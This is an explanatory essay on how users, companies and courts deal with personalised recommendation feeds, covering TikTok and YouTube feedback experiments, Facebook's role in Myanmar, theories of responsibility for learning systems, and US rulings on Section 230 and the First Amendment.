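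TikTok also lets people filter out videos by keyword and choose to see more or less of some broad topics. Many videos have no hashtags, and creators use code words to avoid moderation, so a user who blocks "diet" may still get videos about dieting. Topic settings are broad, so someone who turns down fitness to avoid videos about extreme weight loss will probably see fewer stretching videos too.

In November 2025 YouTube began testing a home page that some users could change by typing what they wanted to see. A sentence could express such a wish better than a slider, but the system still has to turn it into a choice of videos. Staff also have to decide in advance how much weight to give the instruction when it conflicts with the user's behaviour, as when someone asks for fewer celebrity videos and then watches every one that appears.

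### An experiment with "Not interested"

The "Not interested" button is the most direct way to reject a video on TikTok, though users have to find it in the share menu or press and hold the video. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well it works. They chose cooking, fitness and sports betting as topics and ran test accounts in the mobile app on simulated Android phones.

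In each run, a new account searched for a topic and watched the first 25 results. It then went through 200 videos in its For You feed, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. Videos on the topic made up 44.5% of the feed for cooking and for sports betting, and 38% for fitness. For accounts that skipped every video, the shares were 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% each for fitness and sports betting.

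To compare reactions fairly, the researchers needed several accounts with the same viewing history. They recorded the messages the app sent to TikTok about what the first account had watched in its feed, altered them to look like they came from new accounts, and resent them. In a check with cooking videos, four accounts copied this way got about as many cooking videos as the original. The researchers could then make the copies behave differently and attribute any consistent difference between their feeds to that behaviour.

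A first test with cooking used two accounts for each reaction and 200 videos per account:

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then tapped "Not interested" | 4.75% |

Skipping cooking videos cut their share by nearly half compared with watching them, and tapping the button cut it by 84%, to about the level of an account with no known interests. The two accounts that tapped the button received only 19 cooking videos between them, so each needed about ten taps. They had watched each video before rejecting it, so the tap outweighed the effect of watching, which normally brings more similar videos.

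The researchers then ran the full experiment five times for each topic. Using the button and skipping both reduced the unwanted videos. The button worked significantly better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs, and in the other five the difference was too small to be sure of.

In the last stage, half of the accounts stopped rejecting the topic and went back to watching it for another 200 videos, while the others continued as before. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when an account that had gone back received significantly more videos on the topic than its matching account that had not.

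| Result, in runs out of five | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button worked significantly better than skipping | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Relapse after skipping | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Relapse after "Not interested" | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The test for a relapse was strict. If the account that kept rejecting the topic got 10 videos about it out of 200, the other account would have needed about 25 to count as a relapse. The test may therefore have missed smaller increases, particularly for sports betting, which is a rarer subject on TikTok.

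A relapse also doesn't prove that TikTok ignored anybody's wishes. These accounts watched every video on the topic to the end, and a person who does that may have changed their mind. A recommender that never responded to renewed interest would also be annoying. But someone trying to give up betting may watch one of these videos in a weak moment, and TikTok can't tell from the watch time that they would rather not have seen it. For that person, "Not interested" is a signal that later behaviour can outweigh, rather than a block on the topic.

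The accounts behaved far more consistently than people do. They responded to only one topic, rejected every video identified as being about it, and never liked or shared anything. A language model judged from the text around each video whether it was on topic, and it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos in a check against human judgements. The researchers say their results don't undermine reports from users who found the button useless. A large fall in unwanted videos can still leave more than a person hoped for. The researchers also didn't test mental health videos, which some TikTok users find hardest to get rid of.

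### YouTube's buttons and Mozilla's volunteers

Mozilla had reached a much more negative conclusion about YouTube in 2022. More than 20,000 people installed its browser extension, which added a button for rejecting a recommendation. The extension randomly assigned people to groups, and the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback for each group, or none for a comparison group. Mozilla then counted how often YouTube later recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

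"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. A dislike prevented 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* tested YouTube with automated accounts a year later and found that "Not interested" removed 88% of the unwanted recommendations on the home page. That is close to the result for TikTok and eight times the effect that Mozilla found. YouTube may have improved the button since Mozilla's study, but the methods differ enough to explain much of the gap. An automated account repeatedly rejects a whole topic, whereas a volunteer may reject one video about a film and then watch another. Mozilla also counted similar videos wherever YouTube recommended them, including beside a playing video, where the later study found that the button had little effect.

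Mozilla's result is probably the better guide to what people get from using a button occasionally, at least on YouTube as it was then. The automated tests show what persistent use can achieve. In a survey for the later study, 44% of 300 American YouTube users didn't know that the button existed, so they couldn't benefit from it.

### Resets that last 200 videos

In March 2023 TikTok introduced a reset, known internally as Algo Refresh, which was meant to let users start their For You feed again rather than reject videos one by one. New York alleges that TikTok set aside a user's earlier history for only 200 videos after a reset, then began using it again. Someone who watches 500 videos a day would reach that limit within a day. According to Biometric Update, the state also says that TikTok kept using the history to personalise advertising throughout.

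If the allegation is right, the feature acts more like a pause than a reset. It could still help users who watch different videos during the pause, because those videos also become part of their history. But users who believe their old history has been erased have no reason to make that effort.

New York also alleges that TikTok ran three experiments in 2023 in which some users got a reset button that appeared to work but reset nothing. The groups given this button totalled more than 63,000 users, though some people may have been in more than one group. The state says TikTok then compared these users' time in the app, and the advertising revenue they generated, with those of people who had the real feature.

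People who ask for a reset differ from people who don't, so a placebo group lets a company compare users who all asked for one. But TikTok could have learned much the same, without misleading anyone, by showing the button to only some users. That test would have needed more people, because most users who see a reset button never press it, though TikTok has plenty of users. One of its product managers objected at the time that a "placebo group completely conflicts" with a feature meant to give people control. Another employee defended the method as common.

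TikTok broadly denies New York's allegations and disputes its description of Algo Refresh. The company told Reuters that it routinely tests features to see how well they work in real conditions.

### Leaving the personalised feed

Users can also opt out of personalised recommendations. Facebook has a feed of recent posts from friends and pages in chronological order. YouTube's home page shows few or no recommendations to people who have switched off and cleared their watch history. In the European Union, where the law requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, TikTok users can switch to videos that are popular where they live.

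Turning off personalisation takes effect at once and is the only control that removes the personal predictions altogether. It also makes users give up the most. Someone who wants no more videos about dieting loses the good recommendations for music and football as well. When the Indian platform replaced its personalised feed with random posts, people spent 35% less time there, so many of them evidently missed the old selection. As on X, a chronological feed still shows the accounts that the user followed while the ranking was on.

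### Averages and single recommendations

With these tools, staff have strong control over averages. They can set a target, such as limiting sad videos to a fifth of each user's feed or cutting the borderline material Americans watch through recommendations by 70%, and run experiments to measure how close they have come. TikTok, for example, chose to leave 10% of its users without a safeguard.

A random draw put Nasca's account in the test group, and the models selected his videos. Staff could have changed his feed within minutes by taking the account out of the test or blocking videos about suicide, but they would first have had to notice what the feed was showing. According to *Razkrili dokumente*, TikTok reviewed the account in 2023 after Bloomberg asked why it was still receiving recommendations about suicide a year after his death.

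Staff can therefore correct almost any recommendation that someone brings to their attention, and they can pick a few by heating, but they can't do either for the rest. YouTube Shorts gets 200 billion views a day, so a safeguard that fails in one view out of a million fails 200,000 times a day. Engineers can work to halve that number, but they can't check those views beforehand because the system hasn't marked them as different from any others.

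## Who is responsible when no one chose the item

When no employee chose to recommend a harmful video, and none could have spotted it beforehand among billions of others, it isn't obvious who is to blame. Philosophers usually hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control, meaning they could have acted differently, and knew the relevant facts. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, while a nurse who gives the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle has control but lacks knowledge. Ignorance is an excuse, though, only if the person couldn't reasonably have found out.

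### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that the makers of learning machines may fail both conditions. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies how it will behave, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts the consequences. For example, people who burn down their house with a candle are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

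Nobody can specify in advance exactly how a learning machine will behave. Matthias imagines an office tower lift that learns from its passengers' movements and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The lift has changed its own parameters since it was installed, so the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent that wait. A system that learns by trial and error must also make some errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap", in which nobody had enough control over the machine to be fairly held responsible for what it did.

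The models behind a feed are at least as unpredictable as the lift, but the argument about makers and operators doesn't carry over well. A lift company sells its product to the owner of a building. YouTube, Facebook and TikTok build their recommenders and also run them, and their staff can change a weight within minutes. (The American TikTok, where ByteDance licenses the algorithm to a separate venture, may be an exception.)

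Matthias also argues that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't help us decide who is responsible for the one that failed. That is fair for a single failure, but platform staff compare versions of the recommender by their averages. If they launch a version that they know will show twice as many sad videos to teenagers, they have chosen the higher rate without choosing any of the videos. So they may be responsible for how often such items appear even if they aren't responsible for a particular one.

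### Two replies to Matthias

One reply is that the company chose to launch an unpredictable system. Someone who throws a stone off a bridge without looking can't know whom it will hit, but they control the throw and know that people walk below. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings. But he calls this a separate point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell.

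That may be true of a tower with ninety floors and sixteen lifts, but feeds can be chronological or random instead. People tend to use those feeds less, which is a real drawback, but a company can't claim it had no choice. It can still argue that the benefits justify the risk, as Matthias does for a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, where patients are better off overall despite some false alarms. The argument is weaker when the people at risk are not the ones who benefit.

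A company that chooses to take a risk isn't equally responsible for every result. One that tested carefully and still caused a harm nobody had foreseen deserves less blame than one that ignored warnings. It may still owe the victims an explanation, which Matthias counts as a form of responsibility.

The other reply is that, after launch, a company learns from complaints, research and its own tests what the system does. Once it knows about a harm it can reduce, leaving the system unchanged is also a decision. Staff can act on a harm without understanding why the model produces it.

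### Many hands

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a different difficulty, the problem of "many hands", which is how to attribute moral responsibility for an outcome that many people helped to cause. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits her argument for machine learning.

At a platform, one person designs a survey, another trains the model, an analyst runs the test and a manager approves the weight. The analyst may see that the number of comments rose without reading any of them, and the moderator who reads them may never have heard of the weight. Perhaps no single employee has both control over the weight and knowledge of its effects, even though the company has both.

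When assigning responsibility, it makes sense to start with the company, because it decides who has access to what information. Individuals should be considered too, because some decisions can be traced to one person, such as the condition that Mark Zuckerberg reportedly set in 2020 on reducing false and divisive posts.

Nissenbaum named three other barriers to accountability: dismissing failures as unavoidable bugs, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it.

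### What Facebook knew about Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of ethnic cleansing against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the west of the country. According to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), the forces killed thousands of people, burned down hundreds of villages and drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. UN investigators later called for senior officers to be prosecuted for genocide.

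Most people in Myanmar had only recently come online. *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* (Schissler, 2024) recounts that a SIM card cost nearly $1,000 in the early 2010s and just over $1 by early 2014. The vast majority of new users joined only Facebook. In 2016 the country's largest telephone company launched a version of Facebook that let people read text for free. The number of monthly users then more than doubled from a little over 7 million, according to Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part II*.

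Amnesty International documents repeated warnings to Facebook between 2012 and 2017. Activists travelled to the company's California headquarters several times and told staff explicitly that the platform risked contributing to a genocide. In July 2014, a viral post falsely accused two Muslim men of raping a Buddhist girl in Mandalay, and people died in the riots that followed. The authorities temporarily blocked Facebook because of its part in the violence. In mid-2014, the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator for all of Myanmar, based in Dublin.

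The company also had more general warnings from its own researchers. Amnesty cites internal studies from 2012 onwards indicating that the company's algorithms could cause serious harm. Internal research from 2016 found that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism.

In 2018 Meta, then called Facebook, admitted that it hadn't done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. Meta told Amnesty that it had since invested significantly in Myanmar, but it would not discuss the years before 2017 because of pending lawsuits.

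### What three inquiries found

TIME reported that Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the UN's fact-finding mission, said in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role" in the violence, adding that in Myanmar social media meant Facebook. His phrase is often quoted, but the mission's written report, published later that year, was more cautious. According to Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018), the report called the role of social media "significant" and described Facebook as a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate. It also asked for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence.

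Facebook commissioned its own assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which reported in October 2018. As Schissler quotes them, the consultants found that Facebook had become a means for spreading hate and that posts "have been linked to offline violence". They added that the relationship between the posts and the harm was not fully understood.

Amnesty International went much further in 2022, concluding that Meta had "substantially contributed" to the abuses and owes the survivors a remedy. According to Amnesty, Meta's algorithms contributed by actively promoting hatred of the Rohingya, which helped the military. Amnesty had internal documents, disclosed by Frances Haugen, that the earlier inquiries lacked. One, from August 2019, attributes part of the success of hate speech to virality, recommendations and optimising for engagement. However, several of the documents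 Amnesty relies on date from 2019 and describe Facebook as a whole. They make it likely that ranking also spread hatred in Myanmar two years earlier, but don't show how much.

### Separating ranking from moderation and propaganda

Facebook's algorithm had many hateful posts to rank. According to Amnesty International, people linked to the military and to radical Buddhist groups systematically flooded Facebook with posts against the Rohingya. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, analyses posts on 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017 to establish the military's role in spreading them.

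New America's *How Much Is Facebook Really to Blame for Ethnic Cleansing in Myanmar?* points out that hostility to the Rohingya was already mainstream and that the authorities often spread the false stories. A chronological feed would also have shown the military's posts to everyone who followed its pages.

Weak moderation left such posts online. The UN mission repeatedly reported one that called a human rights defender a "national traitor", and described the company's response as slow and ineffective. People shared the post more than 1,000 times, and many of the comments called for the man's death.

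Any formula that rewards comments would count those threats in the post's favour. But Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula dates from January 2018, after the worst of the violence, so it can't explain what happened in 2017. The earlier ranking also counted comments, but the weight it gave them is not public.

The most direct evidence about ranking in Myanmar comes from a campaign against hate speech. Facebook supported local activists by releasing stickers promoting peace, which people could post under hateful messages. One of the activists told Amnesty International that the algorithms treated each sticker as a sign that somebody had enjoyed the post, and so showed the post to more people. This is an activist's observation rather than a finding from Facebook's logs, but one would expect it from a system that counts reactions without distinguishing approval from objection.

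TIME called Facebook's effect on the violence impossible to quantify, given the absence of available data. If the company has kept its logs, they could show how many people saw a military post because they followed the page and how many saw it because the system recommended it. Even then, there would be no single figure for the algorithm's share. The table shows how many people see a hateful post in four situations, with invented numbers:

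| | Weak moderation | Good moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| Chronological feed | 100,000 | 10,000 |

With a ranked feed and weak moderation, the military's post got 300,000 views. A chronological feed would have prevented 200,000 of them, and good moderation would have prevented 270,000. These add up to 470,000, more than the total, because either change alone would have prevented many of the same views. If the military had never written the post, there would have been no views. Ranking can therefore contribute a lot to the damage even when better moderation could have prevented most of it.

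Schissler objects that people now treat the causal link between Facebook and the genocide as an established fact, and that most research looks only at posts about the Rohingya. Schissler argues that those who organise a genocide also have to control dissent on their own side, and that Facebook let people threaten dissenters in public. The threats against the "national traitor" seem to be an example. If this is right, Facebook may have contributed to the genocide in ways that rules against hate speech would not cover. Ranking may have mattered less for these threats, since a threat can frighten people in any feed where they can read it.

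### Whether users are responsible

Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president for global affairs, argued in *You and the Algorithm* (2021) that users influence what they see, and objected to critics who portray people as the playthings of machines. In the full essay, republished by SmartCompany, he compared the feed to a dinner for which one partner buys the ingredients and the other cooks. Users choose their friends, pages and groups, and the algorithm ranks the resulting posts. He added that polarising material also spreads on messaging apps, which don't rank anything.

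Clegg doesn't place all the responsibility on users. He writes that Facebook's decision makers "set the parameters of the algorithms" and decide what content is acceptable.

His comparison works best for Facebook as it was then. TikTok and YouTube choose from all their videos, so their users have much less influence over what the algorithm can pick. Clegg admits that users also know much less than the couple in the kitchen. The people who posted peace stickers in Myanmar wanted fewer people to see the hatred, but may have caused more people to see it because they didn't know how the system would count a sticker. Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User* argues more broadly that Clegg wrongly assumes everybody is a rational person making informed decisions.

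Better information wouldn't solve the whole problem either. If I choose to watch videos that make me miserable, my choice may partly excuse the company, but it can't excuse harm to somebody else, such as a Rohingya family who had no say in what their neighbours' feeds contained.

### Whether the company is responsible

Amnesty International holds Meta responsible because its systems keep people on the platform to sell advertising, and inflammatory posts are good at keeping them there. Clegg replies that advertisers don't want to appear next to hatred, and that hate speech made up only seven or eight of every 10,000 views on Facebook. That figure is an average for the whole platform, so it is weak evidence about Myanmar in 2017. He also points out that the 2018 change to the ranking cut the time people spent on Facebook by 50 million hours a day. The company was evidently willing to accept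 some losses, though staff also hoped the change would keep people from leaving.

Control over the objective matters more to this argument than profit. A charity that ran the same system and ignored the same warnings would be just as responsible. Profit helps explain why a company might ignore warnings, and it gives the company the means to make amends. Rohingya refugees, for example, asked Meta for $1 million for education in their camps.

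No user, creator or advertiser could have changed what the recommender was set to increase, so the company is responsible for that choice. That does not make the company responsible for everything on its platform in the same way as the people who wrote it. In September 2017 Min Aung Hlaing, the head of Myanmar's army, posted on Facebook that the country "has no Rohingya race". He is responsible for writing that, and Facebook is responsible for leaving his account open until 2018 and for any promotion its system gave the post.

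### Whether the algorithm is responsible

The historian Yuval Noah Harari treats the algorithm as an agent. In his book *Nexus*, he writes that Facebook's algorithms made "active and fateful decisions by themselves" and were more like newspaper editors than printing presses. The Monday Morning Memo reproduces the passage in *How Facebook’s Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar*.

Harari contrasts two Buddhist monks. Wirathu spread hatred of Muslims, and Harari says the algorithms recommended his posts to hundreds of thousands of people. Vithuddha sheltered more than 800 Muslims in his monastery and told a mob they would have to kill him first. Harari argues that the algorithms could have recommended sermons on compassion instead.

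Harari is right that Facebook's admission that it "wasn't doing enough" is incomplete. It covers the failure to remove other people's posts, but a ranked feed also promotes some posts over others. However, the algorithms could have favoured the sermons only if people had reacted to them more or staff had changed the objective. An editor can consider whether a story might get someone killed, but a formula that adds up predicted reactions includes that risk only if somebody adds a term for it. The formula also can't explain its rankings, feel regret or compensate refugees.

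Holding the algorithm morally responsible would leave nobody answerable to the victims, which is the danger Nissenbaum described as blaming the computer. But if Harari's argument is read as an account of what caused the harm, it makes the company more responsible, because the company appointed the algorithm as "editor" and chose what to reward it for.

### Whether everyone shares the responsibility

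Sawyeddollah, a 21-year-old Rohingya refugee, told Amnesty International that his people were "living in this hell because of many different [actors], including Facebook". New America similarly holds that existing prejudice and the authorities' lies don't excuse Facebook's failures.

This is the most convincing of the four positions, provided that sharing responsibility doesn't mean dividing a fixed amount of it. If a soldier burns down a house after believing propaganda that a platform spread, his guilt and the platform's responsibility don't reduce each other.

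Saying that everyone is responsible is not very helpful unless we also ask what each party controlled and knew. The officers who ordered the attacks had full control and knowledge of what they were doing. The same is true of creators who knowingly write incitement and users who post death threats. Someone who passed on the Mandalay rumour believing it was true had control but not knowledge, though perhaps they should have checked. Advertisers do not control ranking, but they can threaten to leave together, as well-known brands did in 2020. Their responsibility depends on whether they knew what their money supported.

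### How the answer changes over time

The company's share of responsibility also varies from one decision to the next. When it chooses the objective, it has complete control but only a general knowledge of the possible effects. In 2012 staff could have known that rewarding engagement might spread harmful posts, and some of their own studies indicated this. They could not have known that soldiers would burn Rohingya villages five years later. Choosing engagement as a proxy gave the company a duty to look for the harm that such a proxy can do, though the choice was not in itself a serious wrong.

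Staff decide where a system launches and how many people monitor it. When free access arrived in Myanmar in 2016, activists had been warning the company for four years, and the Mandalay riots had happened two years earlier. Unpredictability, which Matthias treats as an excuse, counts against the company here, because the less staff can predict what a system will do in a new country, the more they need colleagues who can read the language and notice when it goes wrong. Meta has never disclosed exactly how many Burmese-speaking moderators it had in 2017. If it had too few to see what was happening, it can't use its ignorance as a defence, because it could have hired more.

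Once a company learns of harm, its staff know that more harmful posts will come, so it no longer matters much that nobody can predict the next one. After Mandalay, Facebook knew that a false post could set off deadly violence. It could not stop the army from persecuting people, but it could hire moderators, respond to reports and recommend unchecked material less often. It also had a duty to find out whether its remedies worked. One of them, the peace stickers, may have made matters worse.

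A company can fulfil this duty without removing every hateful post. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* found that, a decade later, Facebook still has hate speech serious enough for international law to allow or require restrictions. The continued presence of such posts doesn't by itself show that the company neglected its duty. To show that, one would have to look at what the company tried.

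The company has the least excuse when it knows of a fix and declines it. Before the violence in Myanmar, the obvious fix was to hire more people who could read Burmese. Meta says it hired "dozens" in 2018, and it is hard to see why it couldn't have done so earlier. The evidence about ranking is weaker. The 2016 research shows that staff knew recommendations could make extremism worse, but not that the company rejected a particular change for Myanmar.

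Later cases are clearer. In 2020, for example, Zuckerberg reportedly set the condition that a fix for false posts must not reduce interaction too much. A company can be right to decline a fix, for instance if it would also bury posts by people protesting against a corrupt government. If the company gives that reason, it is weighing one harm against another, and others can dispute its judgement. But if it declines because a metric would fall, it has put the metric ahead of people it knew to be at risk.

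TikTok's test of its safeguard against runs of similar videos shows how responsibility can change during an experiment. In the first weeks, the company could say it didn't yet know whether the safeguard worked. If early results showed that it did, TikTok was then choosing, each week the test continued, to withhold a known fix from 15 million people.

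## How American courts treat recommendations

In 2021 Rohingya refugees sued Meta for damages in an American court over its part in the violence in Myanmar, and they lost. The trial judge ruled that they had missed a two-year deadline for suing. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, also ruled against them, but on the ground that Section 230 protects Meta. This 1996 statute bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided.

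The appeal judges found that the refugees were trying to hold Meta liable as a publisher of other people's posts, because their theories of harm depended on what the posts said, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The judges did not decide whether Facebook's ranking had helped to cause the violence. The refugees also argued that the judges should apply the law of Myanmar, which does not protect companies from liability as publishers of other people's posts. The judges rejected this argument, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* (2026).

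### Publisher, speaker or manufacturer

American judges have described a recommendation as the publication of someone else's speech, as the platform's own speech, or as the working of a product. If a feed shows a girl hundreds of videos about extreme dieting and her parents sue the platform for negligently designing the feed, their chances depend heavily on which description the court accepts.

| Description of the recommendation | Section 230 | First Amendment | The parents' claim |
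|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing users' videos | Protects the platform | May protect its choices as an editor | Usually fails at the start |
| The platform's own speech | Does not apply | Protects the platform, with exceptions | Gets past Section 230 but may fail on free speech |
| The working of a product | Does not apply | Gives little or no protection | Goes ahead if the parents can support it |

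The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech. It limits the damages courts can award as well as the laws states can pass.

A platform that loses the protection of Section 230 can still win the case. The parents would have to prove that the company owed their daughter a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused her illness, and that a careful company would have foreseen such harm. In an order published by FindLaw, a federal judge let school districts sue social media companies for negligence, but she removed the parts of their claims that Section 230 or the First Amendment barred and the parts where other people's unforeseeable acts had broken the chain of causation.

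### Why the appeals courts disagree

The Fourth Circuit's *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc.* (2025) states the first description most clearly. In June 2015 Dylann Roof, a white supremacist, shot nine people dead at a Black church in Charleston, South Carolina. The church's pastor was one of the victims, and his daughter sued Meta. She alleged that Facebook's algorithm, designed to maximise engagement, had recommended racist material to Roof and helped to radicalise him.

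The court, which covers South Carolina and four other states, dismissed her claims in February 2025. The judges reasoned that she was attacking the way Facebook "sorts, arranges, and distributes third-party content", which is what publishers do, and that automating this work made no difference. They accepted that Facebook directs racist content to receptive users for profit, but said only Congress could change the law.

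Judge Allison Rushing disagreed in part, objecting to how far the majority had extended Section 230, according to Midpage's case summary, *M.P. v. Meta Platforms*. In her view, when Facebook suggests that a user join a group, the suggestion is Facebook's own speech. The distinction is attractive because no user wrote the suggestion, but putting a post at the top of a feed also amounts to a suggestion. A court that adopted her view would have to explain why only the group suggestion counts as Facebook's own speech.

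The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, had already adopted the second description in *Anderson v. TikTok*, decided in August 2024 (Mondaq's summary gives February). Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after trying the "Blackout Challenge", in which people film themselves choking until they faint. Her mother alleged that TikTok had recommended a video of the challenge on her For You page.

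The judges relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided the previous month, in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own expression. Section 230 covers only information that somebody else provides, so the judges reasoned that it did not cover TikTok's selection if that selection was TikTok's own speech. They limited this reasoning to recommendations, and said the result might differ if the girl had found the video by searching for it.

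*Anderson* is weak where it assumes that a selection can't be both the platform's expression and the publication of other people's speech. A newspaper that picks ten letters from a thousand expresses a view about which ones deserve readers, but it also publishes what the writers wrote. Congress had this kind of selection in mind in 1996. A New York court had ruled the year before that the online service Prodigy was liable as a publisher because it moderated its message boards, and Congress wanted services to be able to moderate without that risk.

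The Third Circuit's stronger point is that it is unfair for platforms to claim a feed as their own when a state tries to regulate it, then disclaim it when a victim sues. A New York appeals court saw no problem with platforms doing both. In a 2025 ruling quoted by Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting* (2025), it described their position as "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" and held that they have both protections. That reading of the law is defensible because the two protections come from different texts and no rule makes a defendant choose between them, but whether Congress should have given platforms both is a separate question.

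A federal court in Delaware has since applied *Anderson* to former governor Mike Huckabee's suit against Meta. Meta uses machine learning to predict what will hold users' attention and to decide which posts and advertisements go at the top, and the court treated this as Meta's own speech.

### The Ninth Circuit follows a precedent that some of its judges dislike

The Ninth Circuit matters most in practice because Meta, YouTube and many of the people suing them are in California. In the Rohingya case it declined to follow *Anderson* and held that recommending posts is a form of publishing. It also said that *Moody* had not changed its earlier decisions on Section 230. In two concurring opinions, however, judges argued that *Anderson* was right. One of them urged the court to reconsider its precedents with a larger panel, which, unlike a three-judge panel, can overrule them.

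Eric Goldman, a law professor who runs Technology & Marketing Law Blog and favours a broad Section 230, complains that the panel went out of its way to criticise the statute. The trial judge had not mentioned Section 230, and the panel asked both sides for extra arguments about it. His objection to the procedure seems fair, but it doesn't address the concurring judges' reasoning.

In 2025, the Ninth Circuit ruled on a lawsuit against Twitter by victims of child sexual abuse over images of themselves on the site. According to the text at Hall Approved, the judges dismissed a claim that Twitter's search features amplified such posts, but allowed a claim that its system for reporting them was defective. They reasoned that Twitter acts as a publisher when it helps people find posts, but that a defective reporting form has nothing to do with publishing.

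The Supreme Court has had two chances to settle the matter but has not done so. In 2023 it heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, in which families of people killed by the terrorist group ISIS argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. According to Mondaq's *Commonwealth v. Meta*, many lawyers expected a ruling on recommendations, but the justices decided the case on other grounds. In 2025 they declined to hear the Charleston case.

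The petition in that case, *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), described the appeals courts as "intractably divided". Meta's lawyers at Gibson Dunn (2025) replied that the daughter would lose anyway, because the Fourth Circuit had also found that her complaint failed under South Carolina law. The justices gave no reasons for refusing the petition, and a refusal does not endorse the lower court's view. But Meta's lawyers identified a real obstacle, because a ruling on Section 230 won't help a plaintiff who can't show that the feed caused a shooting.

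### What *Moody* left open

Florida and Texas had passed laws to stop large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the political views they expressed. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis. A majority also said that a platform expresses itself, much as an editor does, when it applies its own content standards, such as a rule against hate speech, to a feed.

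The majority limited this explanation in a footnote, saying it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote in a separate opinion that such feeds might be different, because it isn't obvious that a platform is expressing anything when its algorithm simply shows each user whatever it predicts that user will like.

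Barrett also raised a doubt about artificial intelligence. An owner who decides that certain posts are hateful and writes an algorithm to remove them has made an expressive choice. But an owner might instead tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to determine which ones those are. Barrett asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made the choice in that case, but she did not answer the question.

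The question matters in practice because people and models both shape real feeds, as when YouTube demotes borderline videos. On Barrett's account, those demotions are probably expressive to the extent that they carry out people's judgement. The case for protecting YouTube's choice to recommend the jazz video to the tennis fan is weaker, because nobody at YouTube had a view about tennis and jazz.

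The Third Circuit thought the footnote in *Moody* did not cover TikTok, because the mother alleged that its algorithm responded to a child's age and other personal details, not solely to what the child did online. This reasoning addresses only part of the footnote. The Supreme Court was contrasting users' behaviour with standards about content, and age is another fact about the user. Using someone's age to guess what they will watch does not in itself express a judgement about the videos.

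### California's law on feeds for minors

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act requires platforms to get verifiable consent from a parent before giving a minor an algorithmic feed that the state regards as addictive. It also limits when platforms may send minors notifications. In *Meta v. Bonta*, Meta, TikTok, Google and YouTube asked the federal court in northern California to block the law while their challenge went ahead. They argued that selecting videos for a user is speech, which was still an open question.

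Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026. He found that the feeds promote users' speech rather than the platforms' own, because they select posts according to what each user has engaged with. He compared a feed to "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests", according to an article on Mondaq, and contrasted this with the moral judgements in the companies' community guidelines. The platforms have appealed, and Davila has declined to suspend enforcement in the meantime.

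The mirror comparison describes well how a model learns from behaviour, but it leaves out the weights in the scoring formula, which reflect what the company values. The result in Davila may still be right, because a choice can matter a great deal without expressing anything. A supermarket puts sweets by the till because people buy them there, and few shoppers would read the arrangement as an opinion about sweets. Choosing a weight because it brought users back looks more like the supermarket's choice than an editor's, but lowering one because staff thought angry politics was bad for the country looks more like an editor's. The First Amendment might then protect some weights in the same formula and not others, which would be awkward for any court to apply.

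The California law also does not restrict much of the companies' clearly expressive work. YouTube could still remove or demote videos under its guidelines in a feed that ignored the child's history. Even if a higher court decides that personalised feeds are speech, the state could still try to justify the restriction as a way to protect children.

The Mondaq article argues that a ruling like Davila's should strengthen the platforms' position under Section 230, because anyone who sues over a feed that merely passes on what users post is suing over other people's speech. The argument works if every feed is either the platform's speech or someone else's. But a court that sees the feed as a product can reject both descriptions, and the platform may then have neither First Amendment nor Section 230 protection.

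*Anderson* and *Bonta* weakened the platforms' legal protection for opposite reasons. The Third Circuit treated TikTok's recommendations as TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. In *Bonta*, Judge Davila denied such recommendations First Amendment protection because he treated them as users' speech. Both rulings could be right if they concerned different feeds, but both cases involved TikTok's For You feed.

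### Claims about design and deception

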